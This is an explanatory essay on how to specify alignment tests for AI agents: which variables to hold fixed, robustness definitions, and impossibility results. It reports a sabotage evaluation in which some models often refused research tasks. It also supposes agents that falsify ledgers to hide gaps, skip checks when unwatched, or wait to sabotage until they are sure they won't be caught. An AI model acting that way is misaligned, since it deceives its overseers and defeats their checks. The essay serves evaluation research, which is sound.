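# Which variables may be held fixed when testing whether an AI agent stays aligned under changed conditions

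## What it means to say that an agent stays aligned

AI alignment research studies whether AI systems try to do what the people who run them want. Much recent work concerns agents, in which a language model (a program that has learnt to continue text) carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and acting on the results. Before a company releases an agent, its staff or an outside body may test it on simulated tasks and look for sabotage, deceit or corner-cutting.

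Testers simulate only a few of an agent's possible runs, but they worry about all the others. To say that an agent stays aligned under changed conditions is to make a claim about how it would behave if things were different. That claim isn't definite until the speaker states what may change and what stays the same. A tester can change four things: the environment around the agent, the random numbers used in a run, the agent's internal state, and its capabilities. Changing each one addresses a different question, and the tester has to decide each time what to hold fixed.

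### The parts of an agent

An agent is built around a model's weights, the billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed afterwards. Given some text, the model computes a long series of intermediate numbers, called activations, and then a probability for every possible next fragment of text. A random draw picks one fragment, which is added to the input, and the cycle repeats. The random numbers behind these draws are the sampling seed. They are separate from the training seed, the random numbers that determined the weights' starting values and the order of the training data. Two runs with the same weights and the same text but different sampling seeds can diverge at the first draw and end in different actions.

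The model's input text starts with a prompt containing its instructions and the task. A scaffold is the software around the model that passes its requests to tools such as a database, feeds back the results and calls the model again until the job is done. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes a model alone, which turns text into text and retains nothing, from an agent, which keeps state, uses tools and works in a loop. Some agents also carry memory from one run to the next. In the experiments of *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (2026), the instructions tell the agent to look through a folder of notes before answering and to record there what it has learnt from feedback. Such an agent may behave differently from one run to the next even though its weights have not changed.

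A tester has to specify which system counts as the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide for developers, says that evaluating an agent means evaluating the scaffold and the model together. A tester could also count only the model as the agent and treat the prompt, tools and memory as its environment. Both definitions are reasonable, but an edit to a memory file changes the agent under the first and its environment under the second.

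### What an alignment test does

The developers' guide also defines terms for testing. A task has defined inputs and success criteria, and each attempt at it is a trial. The transcript records everything the agent wrote and did. The outcome is the state of the world at the end of the trial, which may not match the transcript. For example, an agent can write that it has booked a flight when the airline's database contains no reservation. A grader (a piece of code, another model or a person) scores the transcript, the outcome or both.

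One example of an alignment test is the UK AI Security Institute's study of research sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models the role of research assistant inside an AI company, with opportunities to do safety research badly on purpose. One was OpenAI's GPT-5, and the others were Anthropic's Claude models Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5, the last in an early version from before its release. The scaffold imitated Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with a detailed prompt and a set list of tools. Another copy of Sonnet 4.5 played the user where there was one, made up what the tools returned, and could rewind the conversation to try a different approach.

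Each scenario combined four settings: the purpose of the research, the method, whether the research was on the assistant itself (which might then face replacement), and whether the assistant worked alone or with a user. The testers could therefore remove the threat of replacement, keep the other settings fixed, and see what changed. A grader model flagged possible sabotage, but people who read a sample of the flagged transcripts found only false alarms. The testers found no sabotage by any of the four models, though Sonnet 4.5 and the early Opus 4.5 often openly refused to help. Souly and colleagues add that they tried only a limited set of scenarios, and that a model might wait to sabotage until it was very confident it wouldn't be caught, or until some other trigger occurred.

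### Trying and succeeding

A definition of alignment should distinguish doing research badly on purpose from doing it badly by accident. In 2018 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition that does this, in which an AI system is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. He compares it to a human assistant. An assistant who buys apples for an employer who prefers oranges, because she believes he likes apples, is mistaken about his preference but still aligned. Teaching her more about his tastes makes her a better assistant but not a more aligned one, because it improves her knowledge, while alignment concerns her motives.

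Christiano calls his own definition imprecise. Nobody knows quite what "trying" means for a trained network, and he warns against equating it with whatever training optimised for, since evolution optimised humans for reproduction, yet most of what they do is not driven by it. Other researchers use "alignment" more broadly, to include, for instance, whether a well-meaning system might accidentally corrupt its users' values. The narrow sense is useful for testing because it separates two explanations of the same bad action. Unintended behaviour counts as misaligned when it comes from the agent's objectives, meaning what it is trying to bring about, rather than from ignorance or incompetence.

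There is some evidence that a model's tendencies can vary independently of its abilities. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) measured traits such as risk aversion separately from capability and found that models with similar capabilities differ in these traits, with predictable effects on how well they do particular tasks. However, risk aversion is very different from an objective that conflicts with the user's. Observed behaviour also may not show which disposition a system has. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that two systems can behave identically throughout an evaluation and still have different dispositions.

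### An invented example: the invoice agent

Suppose a company uses an agent to process invoices from its suppliers. The agent compares each invoice with the purchase order and the delivery record, then either marks it as checked in the ledger or passes it to an accountant. A tester gives the agent the same batch of invoices 100 times, resetting its memory before every run and changing only the sampling seed. In 98 runs, the agent processes the batch correctly. In the other 2, it marks an invoice as checked without comparing it with either document.

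The agent may have failed in those 2 runs because it lost its place in a long list. Or its training may have rewarded finished batches, so that it now aims for a ledger with no open items, whether or not anyone did the checking. The first would be a mistake and the second would be misaligned behaviour, even though the failure rate is the same in both cases.

Failures can be sorted by how consistent they are. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) keep a model fixed, give it each task many times (usually at least 30), and split its error into bias, the part that recurs, and variance, the part that changes from run to run. They associate bias with the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and they call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". If a bad run scores 1 and a good run scores 0, the invoice agent's mean squared error is 0.02. Bias accounts for 0.02²,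 or 0.0004, and variance for the remaining 0.0196, so the error-incoherence is 98%. If there were instead 100 different tasks, of which 2 went wrong on every repetition and 98 never did, the overall failure rate would still be 2 in 100, but the error-incoherence would be zero.

That is useful to know, but it doesn't show that the agent is aligned. An agent that intended to skip checks, but did so rarely to avoid notice, could produce the same scatter.

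### Fragile glasses and stable performance

The accountants don't much care about 100 runs that are over. They want to know what the agent would do with next month's invoices, or after six months of accumulated notes. In this respect "stays aligned" works like "fragile". A glass can sit in a cupboard for fifty years, never break, and have been fragile all along. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), it seems that nothing a thing actually does is ever necessary for it to have a disposition of this sort. (Philosophers disagree about how to spell such claims out, since a fragile glass in good packing would survive a blow.)

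"Aligned", like "fragile" and "poisonous", leaves some details unstated. Calling a glass "fragile" doesn't specify whether it would break if someone struck, twisted or shook it. "Poisonous" usually means poisonous to humans, and the listener fills that in without noticing. Two listeners may well fill in different details for "aligned".

Machine learning has had the same trouble with the word "robust", and two philosophers have worked out what is missing. Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, argue that a claim of robustness needs four parts. There is a target, the thing that should stay stable, and a modifier, the thing that changes. There is a domain, the range of changes that the claim covers, and there is a tolerance, the amount by which the target may move. One of their examples is a model that diagnoses COVID-19 from X-ray images: its accuracy is the target, the source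 of the images is the modifier, the domain might be a list of X-ray machines, and a hospital would set the tolerance low. In symbols, with T for the target, M for the modifier, D for the domain, α for the tolerance and d for a measure of distance:

$$\text{for all } m \in D_M:\quad d_T\big(T,\ T|_{do(M)=m}\big) \le \alpha_T$$

The expression do(M)=m means that someone sets the modifier to the value m instead of waiting for that value to occur. The claim is that the target would stay within its tolerance under every such intervention, whether or not anyone carries it out. If the modifier has no causal influence on the target, robustness holds trivially. A single value in the domain that pushes the target outside its tolerance makes the claim false, however rare that value is. An audit of robustness examines a fixed model. Retraining the X-ray model on images from more machines can improve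 it, but this produces a new model that needs its own audit.

This formula needs adjusting before it fits alignment, because it measures distance from where the system started and so rewards steadiness of any kind. If the target is the invoice agent's rate of false marks, which starts at 0.02, and the tolerance is 0.01, then a batch with no false marks counts as a failure of robustness, since the rate has moved by 0.02. Yet an agent that falsifies half its marks on every batch passes. Freiesleben and Grote recognise this problem of consistently bad performance, and hold that robustness is worth analysing only in a model that already performs well. *Functional Emotion Without Character* makes the moral version of this point, that a vicious disposition can be at least as stable as a virtuous one. An alignment test therefore needs a ceiling on bad behaviour, whatever the starting rate.

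The other adjustment is to list which variables the tester will hold at the same value in every condition she compares. She can't hold everything else equal, because changing the modifier M also changes whatever depends on it. For example, a new batch of invoices produces new activations, since the model computes them from its input, and may also lead to new notes in memory.

### A form for stating a test

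With these changes the four parts become a sentence with blanks:

> [This agent], when [this] varies over [this range] and [this] stays fixed, does [this] [always / usually / never above this rate].

A claim that an agent stays aligned must specify what counts as part of the agent. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) warns that a model trained in one scaffold may still behave in undesired ways in another, so a result for one combination of model and scaffold doesn't automatically carry over to others. *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) proposes that every paper that makes a claim about alignment should specify for which deployed configurations its evidence supports that claim.

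People often don't specify the range of conditions. Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Vagueness* that the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but sets no metrics or thresholds for robustness. They also report that an existing standard for neural networks describes robustness as keeping up performance "under any circumstances". *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap in alignment research, where studies in language processing repeatedly leave open how far their results should generalise. The range could be the inputs that an agent will in fact receive or every physically possible input. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls alignment across the first range practical alignment and across the second full alignment.

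What to hold fixed depends on the purpose of the test. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, runs every model in an identical scaffold, because a score from inside a commercial product would partly reflect the product's engineering. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) uses deterministic settings for generating text in its experiments, to separate what a model can do from chance. Those settings are sensible for measuring capability, but a tester who used them on the invoice agent would see the same run every time and would most likely never see the 2 bad ones.

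Anyone who says that an agent stays aligned also needs to state which behaviour counts as misaligned. Souly and colleagues, for example, counted sabotage and refusals separately. For the invoice agent, passing a hard case to an accountant does not count as misaligned.

An agent can usually behave well and still be unlikely to do so every time over several runs. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent that succeeds in 75% of trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three. The invoice agent behaves well in 98% of runs, but if runs are independent and 0.98 is its true rate, the chance of at least one false mark in 35 runs is more than one half. It therefore usually behaves well, but not always. Whether its rate of false marks ever goes above, say, 5 in 100 is a separate question.

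Here is the form filled in for the invoice agent, once for each kind of change:

- Environment: the agent, with its weights, prompt, tools and empty starting memory as they were and the same 100 sampling seeds for each batch, makes a false mark in at most 2 runs in 100 on every batch that the company received last year.
- Random seed: the agent, with the test batch and everything else as it was, makes a false mark in at most 2 runs in 100 across all possible sampling seeds.
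- Internal state: the agent, with the same weights, batch, prompt, tools and 100 seeds, makes a false mark in at most 2 runs in 100 whichever notes from a month of work are in its memory when it starts.
- Capabilities: the agent, with the same batch, seeds and objectives, makes a false mark in at most 2 runs in 100 even once it can predict which invoices the accountants will look at again.

An agent can satisfy some of these and break others. If it loses its place only in long lists, it may do well on the short test batch under every seed and badly on the longer batches that arrive in December. If it once wrote itself a note that a certain supplier's invoices are always in order, it may behave well on every batch when its memory is empty but skip checks when the note is there. An agent whose goal is a tidy ledger, and which makes its checks only because it can't tell which omissions would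 be discovered, might pass with other batches, seeds and notes but fail once it can tell. Greater capability would probably help the agent that merely loses its place. An agent can also fail on the test batch and do well elsewhere. If that batch happens to contain one very confusing invoice, the agent could exceed the limit there and stay under it on nearly everything else the company receives.

The tester's 100 runs give direct evidence on the claim about seeds. The other three claims are about the batch, the starting memory and the level of ability, and she has only one of each, so she has nothing to compare yet.

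## Why a test that allows every change has only one possible result

The form for stating a test has a blank for the range of changes, which a cautious company might fill with "anything at all". A change is admissible under a test if what the agent does after it counts for or against the agent. If every change is admissible, every agent fails, so the test can't tell a good agent from a bad one. Such a test is empty, meaning that its definition settles the result whichever agent is tested. A test that holds everything fixed is also empty, because every agent passes it. Allowing only small changes leads to much the same problem on the most natural definition of "small".

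### An environment that punishes any action

Suppose the invoice agent compares invoice 17 with its purchase order and delivery record, finds that they match, and marks the invoice as checked. The agent knows about the world only through text, and it could have received the same text in a world where a saboteur had wired the ledger so that marking invoice 17 cuts the power to a hospital. The agent can't tell which world it is in, so it makes the mark in both.

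The argument generalises this case:

1. An agent's action depends only on its internal state, its sampling seed and the history of what it has observed and done.
2. For any action after any history, there is an environment that produces the same history and in which that action leads to disaster.
3. An agent is aligned only if there is no environment in which its actions lead to disaster.
4. Therefore no agent is aligned.

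An agent that does nothing also fails, because doing nothing is one of its possible actions, and the saboteur has arranged for the power to go off unless somebody marks invoice 17. Choosing at random doesn't help, because at least one action has a probability above zero, and in some environment that action leads to disaster. Weakening premise 3 to count only avoidable disasters doesn't help either, because in each of these environments any other action would have been safe.

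*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves a theorem that uses the same construction. The setting is general reinforcement learning, in which an agent repeatedly acts and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every history. Its value in an environment is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A policy is Pareto optimal in a set of environments if no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in at least one.

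Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal if the set of environments contains every computable one (every one that a computer program could simulate). Pareto optimality looks like a weak requirement, but one that some policies would fail. Hutter's *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* (2002) had described it as a necessary condition for an agent that aims to be optimal.

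The proof is short. Suppose some policy π is not Pareto optimal. Then a rival policy π′ does at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, so the two must differ. Take the first history after which they choose different actions with some reward still to play for, and say this happens at step k. Now build an environment μ that reproduces this history exactly. If the action at step k is the one π chooses, μ pays a reward of 1 at every step from then on, and otherwise it pays 0 forever. Both policies have earned the same up to step k, so, leaving out a constant that scales the values,

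$$V_\mu^{\pi} - V_\mu^{\pi'} = \sum_{t \ge k} \gamma_t > 0$$

where γ_t is the weight on the reward at step t. The rival does worse than π in μ, which contradicts the assumption that it does at least as well everywhere. Leike and Hutter call environments like μ "buddy environments", since they defend π against its rivals. Their proof covers policies that always choose the same action after the same history. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) has the theorem without that restriction, which matters for language models because they draw their outputs at random.

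Every policy passes in this theorem, while every agent fails in the argument about disasters. The only difference is which branch of μ gives a reward of 1 and which gives 0, so swapping the two rewards turns the buddy into the saboteur. Restricting the test to simple environments doesn't help much, because μ is itself simple, with only finitely many states.

An alternative to testing every environment is to take a weighted average. Shane Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence averages a policy's value over all computable environments, giving more weight to those with shorter descriptions. But the length of a description depends on the programming language. For any computable policy, even "do nothing", Leike and Hutter construct a language in which that policy scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. They put most of the weight on an environment where any departure from the policy earns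 0 forever. Requiring a language that translates easily into a standard one doesn't solve the problem, because someone still has to choose the standard. A weighted average can distinguish between agents, but their ranking depends on the chosen weights.

### What it costs to judge objectives

The best reply to the argument about disasters is to reject premise 3. Carlsmith does this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which judges a system by its objectives, not its outcomes. He grants that any system can be put in a situation where it makes a mistake, is deceived or causes a catastrophe. In his example, Bob wants as many paperclips as possible and builds Fred, a machine that wants the same. In some situations, trying to make paperclips will leave as few as possible, or kill Bob. Fred is still fully aligned with Bob as long as Fred keeps trying to maximise paperclips in all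 these situations.

By this standard, the invoice agent in the saboteur's world is unlucky but not misaligned. The test can also produce different results again, since Fred passes it and a machine that switches to making staples whenever Bob leaves the room fails.

This makes the tester's job harder, though, because she can't observe an objective as she could a disaster. Carlsmith says he has no rigorous account of which failures come from objectives, and he doubts that the line will always be deep or easy to draw. He suggests that, if necessary, one could stop talking about alignment and study unintended or catastrophic behaviour directly. That may be reasonable for a limited set of situations, but judging catastrophes directly across every possible situation brings back premise 3.

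More data alone would not resolve the difficulty. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide an agent into a reward function R, which represents what it wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into behaviour and contains all its skill, bias and confusion. An observer sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R). Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof uses a planner that produces π whatever reward function it is given. In a less contrived example, an agent that chooses the best action according to R behaves exactly like one that chooses the worst action according to −R. So an invoice agent that checks everything correctly may want an accurate ledger and be good at its job, or it may want a false ledger and always choose the action that least serves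 that goal.

Nobody believes the second story, but more testing won't refute it. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy, so there is no further behaviour to observe. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help either, because reversing both the wants and the planner takes very little extra code in any reasonable programming language, though they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The observer has to add what they call normative assumptions, such as a view about which planners are sensible.

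The theorem comes from work on inferring what humans want, but it covers any policy. A tester of AI agents has two advantages. She can assume that an agent that reads invoices well one day has not become completely incompetent the next. She may also be able to look inside the model, which the theorem doesn't account for. Even then, she needs an assumption about which internal patterns count as wanting something.

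Even if she could somehow read the agent's objectives directly, she would still have to decide how closely they must match the intended ones. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models a test that accepts an agent if its values differ from the humans' values on at most a fraction β of all possible states of the world. In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. The humans give a value of 0.9 to both trains going straight, 0.7 or 0.4 to only one turning, depending on which, and 0 to both turning, which causes a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three states but gives the crash a value of 1 disagrees on one state in four. A test with β = 1/4 accepts this agent, which will crash the trains if it has enough power to bring about the state it values most.

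More generally, suppose that the humans prefer some states to others and regard none as perfect. Cross and colleagues prove that some catastrophic set of values can then pass exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states, which means whenever the test tolerates any disagreement. A junction with 20 switches has 1,048,576 settings, so the tolerated rate would have to be below about one in a million to rule out every such set of values. If the humans regard some states as perfect, the limit is looser, because a catastrophic agent must then disagree about all of those states as well as the one it prefers.

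This result shows which values could pass, but not how often training would produce them. It also assumes unlimited optimising power, and Cross and colleagues take it as a reason to build agents that optimise less hard. An agent that processes invoices is far from able to bring about whichever state of the world it likes best. Still, a tester who moves from outcomes, which she can observe, to objectives has to rely on inference, and a rough inference may not be enough.

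### One edit away

A similar argument applies to the agent's internal state. A model's architecture determines how many weights it has and how they combine.

1. Two models with the same architecture differ only in the values of their weights.
2. Anyone with access to the weights can overwrite them with any other list of numbers of the same length.
3. For the architecture in question, some list of weights gives an aligned agent and some other list gives a misaligned one.
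4. Therefore every aligned agent is one edit away from misalignment, and every misaligned agent is one edit away from alignment.

Premise 3 is hard to deny. Someone could train a copy of the model to falsify ledgers, or change its weights so that it ends every reply immediately and pursues nothing. If the test allows every edit, no agent stays aligned under all of them or misaligned under all of them, so a carefully trained agent and one trained to cheat get the same result.

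The natural reply, which Carlsmith gives, is that overwriting a model's weights replaces the agent under test with a different one. He counts only the information that a system receives through the channels its designers intended, and he compares direct changes to the weights with brain surgery, which a soldier's loyalty need not survive. He adds that the distinction between intended channels and direct changes may also become hard to draw.

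I think most testers would accept the reply for a complete overwrite, but it's less convincing for smaller edits. If the company trains its agent a little further on last year's invoices, that changes the weights directly, but the accountants would be right to ask whether the agent still makes its checks. Excluding every edit would leave their question unanswered, so the tester has to allow some edits and exclude others.

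### A table of recorded answers

Instead of allowing every change, a tester might hold everything fixed: the batch, prompt, tools, memory, weights and sampling seed. A condition is one complete setting of everything that can affect a run, so her test has only one condition, and that condition always produces the same run. An agent that behaved well the first time will therefore behave well every time, and no agent's behavior will change during the test.

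If the tester replaces the agent with a table that lists the output at each step of one good run, the table passes. It would also pass if the tester had copied it from a run in which an agent whose only goal is a tidy ledger happened to make all its checks.

The table's pass is correct, since a table has no objectives and so can't be misaligned. But the test would give the same result for two agents that behave alike on this one run and differently on every other, so a pass is no evidence about the other runs.

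A better reply is that nobody needs to hold everything fixed, and a recorded table will run out of entries as soon as the tester varies something. This is right, but Leike and Hutter show that a table can come as close as one likes to any policy's score on Legg and Hutter's measure. The table copies the policy's first k actions for every possible history, then repeats an arbitrary action forever. In any environment, its value differs from the policy's by no more than the share of the total weight given to rewards after step k. If the weight shrinks by 10% with each step, that share is 0.9^k, which is below 1% once k reaches 44.

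The size of the table makes this impractical. Recording a single run of 44 actions takes 44 entries, but if the environment can return either of two observations after each action, covering every history takes 2^44 − 1 entries, or about 18 trillion. The tester can therefore protect herself by being prepared to produce many different histories and by keeping them secret from the developer. A developer who knew her 100 test batches in advance could fill in a table for those.

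### A row of small steps

In *Robustness and trustworthiness in AI*, the philosopher Levin Hornischer (2026) proved that a natural version of the compromise between changing everything and changing nothing also fails. This compromise allows only small changes and requires the agent's behaviour to survive all of them.

Given a behaviour, a measure of distance between inputs, and a margin ε, the behaviour is robust on an input if it also occurs on every input less than ε away from it. The requirement is that the behaviour be robust wherever it occurs. Hornischer's theorem is that a behaviour meeting this requirement occurs on every input or on none, if one can get from any input to any other by steps shorter than ε.

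To see why, suppose that the behaviour occurs on an input s but not on another input s′. Lay out a chain of inputs

$$s = s_0,\ s_1,\ s_2,\ \dots,\ s_N = s' \qquad \text{with } d(s_i, s_{i+1}) < \varepsilon$$

The behaviour occurs on s₀, so the requirement implies that it is robust there and therefore also occurs on s₁, which is less than ε from s₀. The requirement then applies to s₁, so the behaviour also occurs on s₂. After N such steps, the behaviour occurs on s′, which contradicts the assumption that it does not.

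Hornischer states the theorem for input spaces in which any realistic input can change continuously into any other, such as images whose pixels change gradually. A continuous path can always be divided into steps as short as needed. He notes that any similarity relation works, even without continuity, if chains of similar inputs connect all the realistic inputs. For a language model, two prompts might count as similar if they mean the same thing.

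In this example, 101 scenarios contain the same invoice, except that its total exceeds the purchase order by 0 euros in scenario 0, 1 euro in scenario 1, and so on up to 100 euros in scenario 100. The company wants the agent to send invoices with a gap of 50 euros or more to an accountant and mark the rest as checked. The distance between two scenarios is the difference between their gaps in euros, and the margin is 1.5 euros.

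An agent that follows the instruction perfectly sends invoice 50 to the accountant but not invoice 49. These are only 1 euro apart, so sending is not robust in scenario 50 and the agent fails. To meet the requirement, an agent that sends invoice 100 must also send invoice 99, therefore invoice 98, and so on down to invoice 0, which has nothing wrong with it. The only agents that meet the requirement are the one that sends every invoice and the one that sends none, and the company wants neither. Increasing the margin to 10.5 euros raises the number of scenarios in which the behaviour of the agent that follows the instruction perfectly is not robust from one to ten, from 50 to 59.

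An agent should send an invoice to an accountant only sometimes, but it should always avoid misaligned behaviour. For alignment, then, "every input" is the result we want from "every input or none", and the theorem is no objection to an agent that behaves well in all 101 scenarios. But suppose an agent behaves well while the gap is 70 euros or less, and falsifies the ledger to hide anything larger. The tester can't say that wherever this agent is aligned, it is aligned with 1.5 euros to spare, because it behaves well at 70 euros and falsifies the ledger at 71. If she insists on that margin around every scenario in which the agent behaves well, she ends up requiring good behaviour in every scenario.

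She doesn't have to insist on that. If the company only sees gaps of up to 40 euros, she can require a margin of 30 euros around those scenarios and none around the others. This agent meets that requirement, since its first bad scenario is 71. The chain doesn't start, because the margin around scenario 40 doesn't require another one around scenario 41. The claim now has content, but only because she chose which scenarios get a margin.

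The all-or-nothing result applies separately to each cluster of inputs connected by short steps. If gaps between 45 and 55 euros never occurred, the row would split into two clusters, and the obedient agent could send everything in one and nothing in the other. Hornischer accepts that some tasks divide this neatly. In many others, cases that need different answers lie within ε of each other.

The theorem is also relevant to edits, because one can count the weights as part of the condition. Hornischer suggests requiring the same behaviour on similar weights, such as those the model would have had if its training data had arrived in a different order. But a straight line connects any two lists of weights, and it can be divided into arbitrarily small steps. If good behaviour had to survive every small edit at every setting where it occurs, then either all possible weights would have to produce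 it or none could. Banning complete overwrites is therefore not enough. The tester also has to limit her claim to small edits of this particular model, and not require each edited model to keep its behaviour under further edits.

### Four principles that can't all hold

It would be natural to blame the fixed margin for all this. Hornischer's general result needs neither a margin nor a measure of distance. He leaves "robust" and "trustworthy" undefined and assumes only some weak rules of logic and four principles about them:

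- Factivity: if a system shows a behaviour robustly, then it shows that behaviour.
- Robustness: wherever a trustworthy behaviour occurs, it is robust.
- Countermodels: if a trustworthy behaviour is absent on some input, then there is an input on which it is robustly absent.
- Moore-closure: if a behaviour is trustworthy, then so is the fact that nobody can easily trick the system into it. (The system can't be tricked on a given input if it shows the behaviour there already, or if it robustly doesn't.)

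Each of these sounds reasonable. The third, for instance, only means that if we trust a system to recognise a handwritten 7, there should be some image, perhaps a clear 2 or a black square, that it firmly does not call a 7. But together they imply that if a trustworthy behaviour occurs on any of the inputs similar to a given one, it occurs on all of them. A trustworthy behaviour therefore can't have a boundary where it occurs on one side and not on the other.

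If there is a boundary, then on some input s the system doesn't show the trustworthy behaviour, although a similar input would trick it into doing so. By Moore-closure, "can't be tricked" is itself trustworthy, and it is absent on s. By Countermodels, it is then robustly absent on some input t. "Can't be tricked" is absent only when the behaviour is absent but not robustly absent, so both of these conditions hold robustly on t. The first implies that the behaviour is robustly absent on t. The second, by Factivity, implies that it is not. This is a contradiction, so there is no such s. Whenever an input is similar to one that shows the behaviour, it shows the behaviour too, and by the Robustness principle so do all inputs similar to it.

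Hornischer adapted this proof from a well-known puzzle about knowledge. In 1963 the logician Frederic Fitch published an argument that if every truth can be known, then every truth is already known. He owed the argument to an anonymous referee, later identified as Alonzo Church. Hornischer's version replaces knowledge with robustness.

### Three ways to define robustness

Any usable definition of robustness requires giving something up. A fixed margin satisfies all four principles, if every robust behaviour counts as trustworthy, but it rules out any behaviour that differs between neighbouring inputs. Hornischer concludes that this notion is too strong for all but the simplest tasks.

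He then lets the margin depend on the input. A behaviour is robust on an input if it always occurs within some margin of that input, however small. Suppose the gap on the invoice can be any amount, not only whole euros, and an agent sends every gap above 50 euros to the accountant. At 60 euros the margin is 10 euros, and at 50.01 euros it is one cent. The behaviour is therefore robust wherever it occurs, even though it has a boundary at 50 euros.

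Countermodels is the principle that fails here. If the gap is exactly 50 euros, a slightly larger gap would trick this agent into sending an invoice. This isn't true of any other gap, so there is no gap for which it is also true of all the neighbouring gaps.

This definition is too easy to satisfy. Hornischer gives the example of a network that computes the probability that an image shows a stop sign and answers "yes" above 0.9. Typical networks compute continuous functions, so for every image that gets a "yes", there is some tiny margin within which the answer stays the same. Every such classifier therefore counts as robust in recognising stop signs, however it was trained, even if a small sticker can fool it. The definition is even easier to satisfy when inputs come in separate units. In the row of whole-euro scenarios, a margin of half a euro contains only the scenario itself, so every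 behaviour of every agent counts as robust. The same is true of text if distance is the number of characters changed. Requiring a minimum margin would bring back the fixed margin and its problems.

The third definition uses probability. Each input gets a distribution that gives similar inputs more weight, and a behaviour is robust if its probability under that distribution exceeds a threshold, such as 0.7. For the obedient agent and the whole-euro row, we can give equal weight to all scenarios within 10 euros. Around scenario 50, the agent sends 11 of the 21 invoices, or 52%, and it first exceeds the threshold around scenario 54, where it sends 15 of 21, or 71%. With this distribution, sending still fails to be robust in four scenarios, 50 to 53, compared with ten under the fixed margin of 10.5 euros.

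Factivity is the first principle to fail under this definition. Suppose that an agent sends every invoice to the accountant except number 57. Of the 21 invoices around and including number 57, it sends 20, so it counts as robustly sending invoice 57 even though it doesn't send it. This is a serious weakness for alignment, because a single bad input surrounded by good ones goes unnoticed.

Giving up Factivity isn't enough to avoid the general result, either. Hornischer shows that a weaker form of the principle is plausible if the threshold is at least one half, and that his proof needs only this weaker form, so another principle must be given up. His example has two inputs, a and b, and the behaviour occurs only on a. The distribution around a puts 3/4 of its weight on a and 1/4 on b, the one around b puts half on each, and the threshold is 2/3. The behaviour is robust on a, since 3/4 exceeds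 2/3. It is absent on b but not robustly absent on either input, because the weight on its absence is 1/4 around a and 1/2 around b. So Countermodels fails again, which allows the behaviour to occur on one input and not on its neighbour.

A threshold also has the drawback that two behaviours can each meet it while their combination does not. If an agent reads the total on an invoice correctly with probability 0.8 and the supplier's name correctly with the same probability, each behaviour is robust at a threshold of 0.7. If the two are independent, the probability of reading both correctly is only 0.64, so the combined behaviour is not robust. Hornischer still regards the probabilistic definition as the most promising of the three, but leaves open whether it is satisfactory.

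### How large a change it takes

All of these definitions end in a yes or a no. A tester can avoid much of the trouble by asking how large a change it takes to alter the behaviour, instead of whether any change does. For an input s on which the agent behaves well, let

$$r(s) = \min\{\, d(s, s') : \text{the agent behaves badly on } s' \,\}$$

(If there is no smallest such distance, r is the greatest lower bound.) For the agent that hides gaps of more than 70 euros, r is 71 in scenario 0, 31 in scenario 40 and 1 in scenario 70. Hornischer mentions a summary of this kind, the average over inputs of the largest margin that each one allows. Over the 71 scenarios in which this agent behaves well, the average is 36 euros. An agent that starts hiding gaps at 21 euros would average 11. Neither agent has unlimited robustness in any scenario in the row, but the averages show that the first is much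 further from hiding a gap than the second.

In the argument about edits, the same move lets us measure how large an edit it takes to misalign a model. Every aligned model is one edit away from misalignment, but the smallest such edit might be a slight change to a few weights in one model and a rewrite of most of them in another. Likewise, the world in which a mark in the ledger cuts off a hospital's power seems very far from the company's office.

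How far a changed condition is from the original depends on the distance d in the formula, which someone has to choose. Robustness researchers use several distances, and Hornischer notes that which one is right remains an open problem. The choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose two agents behave well on an invoice with nine lines, and each behaves badly on exactly one other invoice. Agent A's bad invoice has one amount that is 6 euros higher, and Agent B's has all nine amounts 1 euro higher. If d is the total change, A's bad invoice is closer (6 euros against 9), so B ranks as more robust. If d is the largest change to any one amount, B's bad invoice is closer (1 euro against 6), so A ranks as more robust.

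| Distance | Agent A | Agent B | More robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of amounts changed | 1 | 9 | B |
| Sum of the changes | 6 | 9 | B |
| Square root of the sum of squares | 6 | 3 | A |

None of the three distances is a mistake. The first may suit a company worried about a supplier who quietly inflates one line. If the company expects small price rises across the board, agent B is the one to worry about, and the first two distances hide that. Hornischer's input-dependent margin avoids this choice because the usual distances on images agree on whether there is any margin, though not on its size.

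Comparing changes of different kinds is harder still. To tell whether an agent is more sensitive to a new batch, a misleading note in its memory or an edit to its weights, a tester must decide how many euros of change count as equal to one note, and how large an edit counts as equal to either. There isn't even a useful measure of distance between sampling seeds, since seeds 5 and 6 need not produce more similar runs than seeds 5 and 5,000.

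## Changing the environment and keeping the agent the same

Changing only one kind of thing at a time lets a tester postpone the problem of comparing different kinds of change. Most alignment tests keep the agent the same and change parts of its environment, such as invoices, deadlines, what colleagues write or what tools return. The environments a test includes determine what it can show.

### Two sets of inputs

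Full and practical alignment, the two standards that Carlsmith defines in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, share the form

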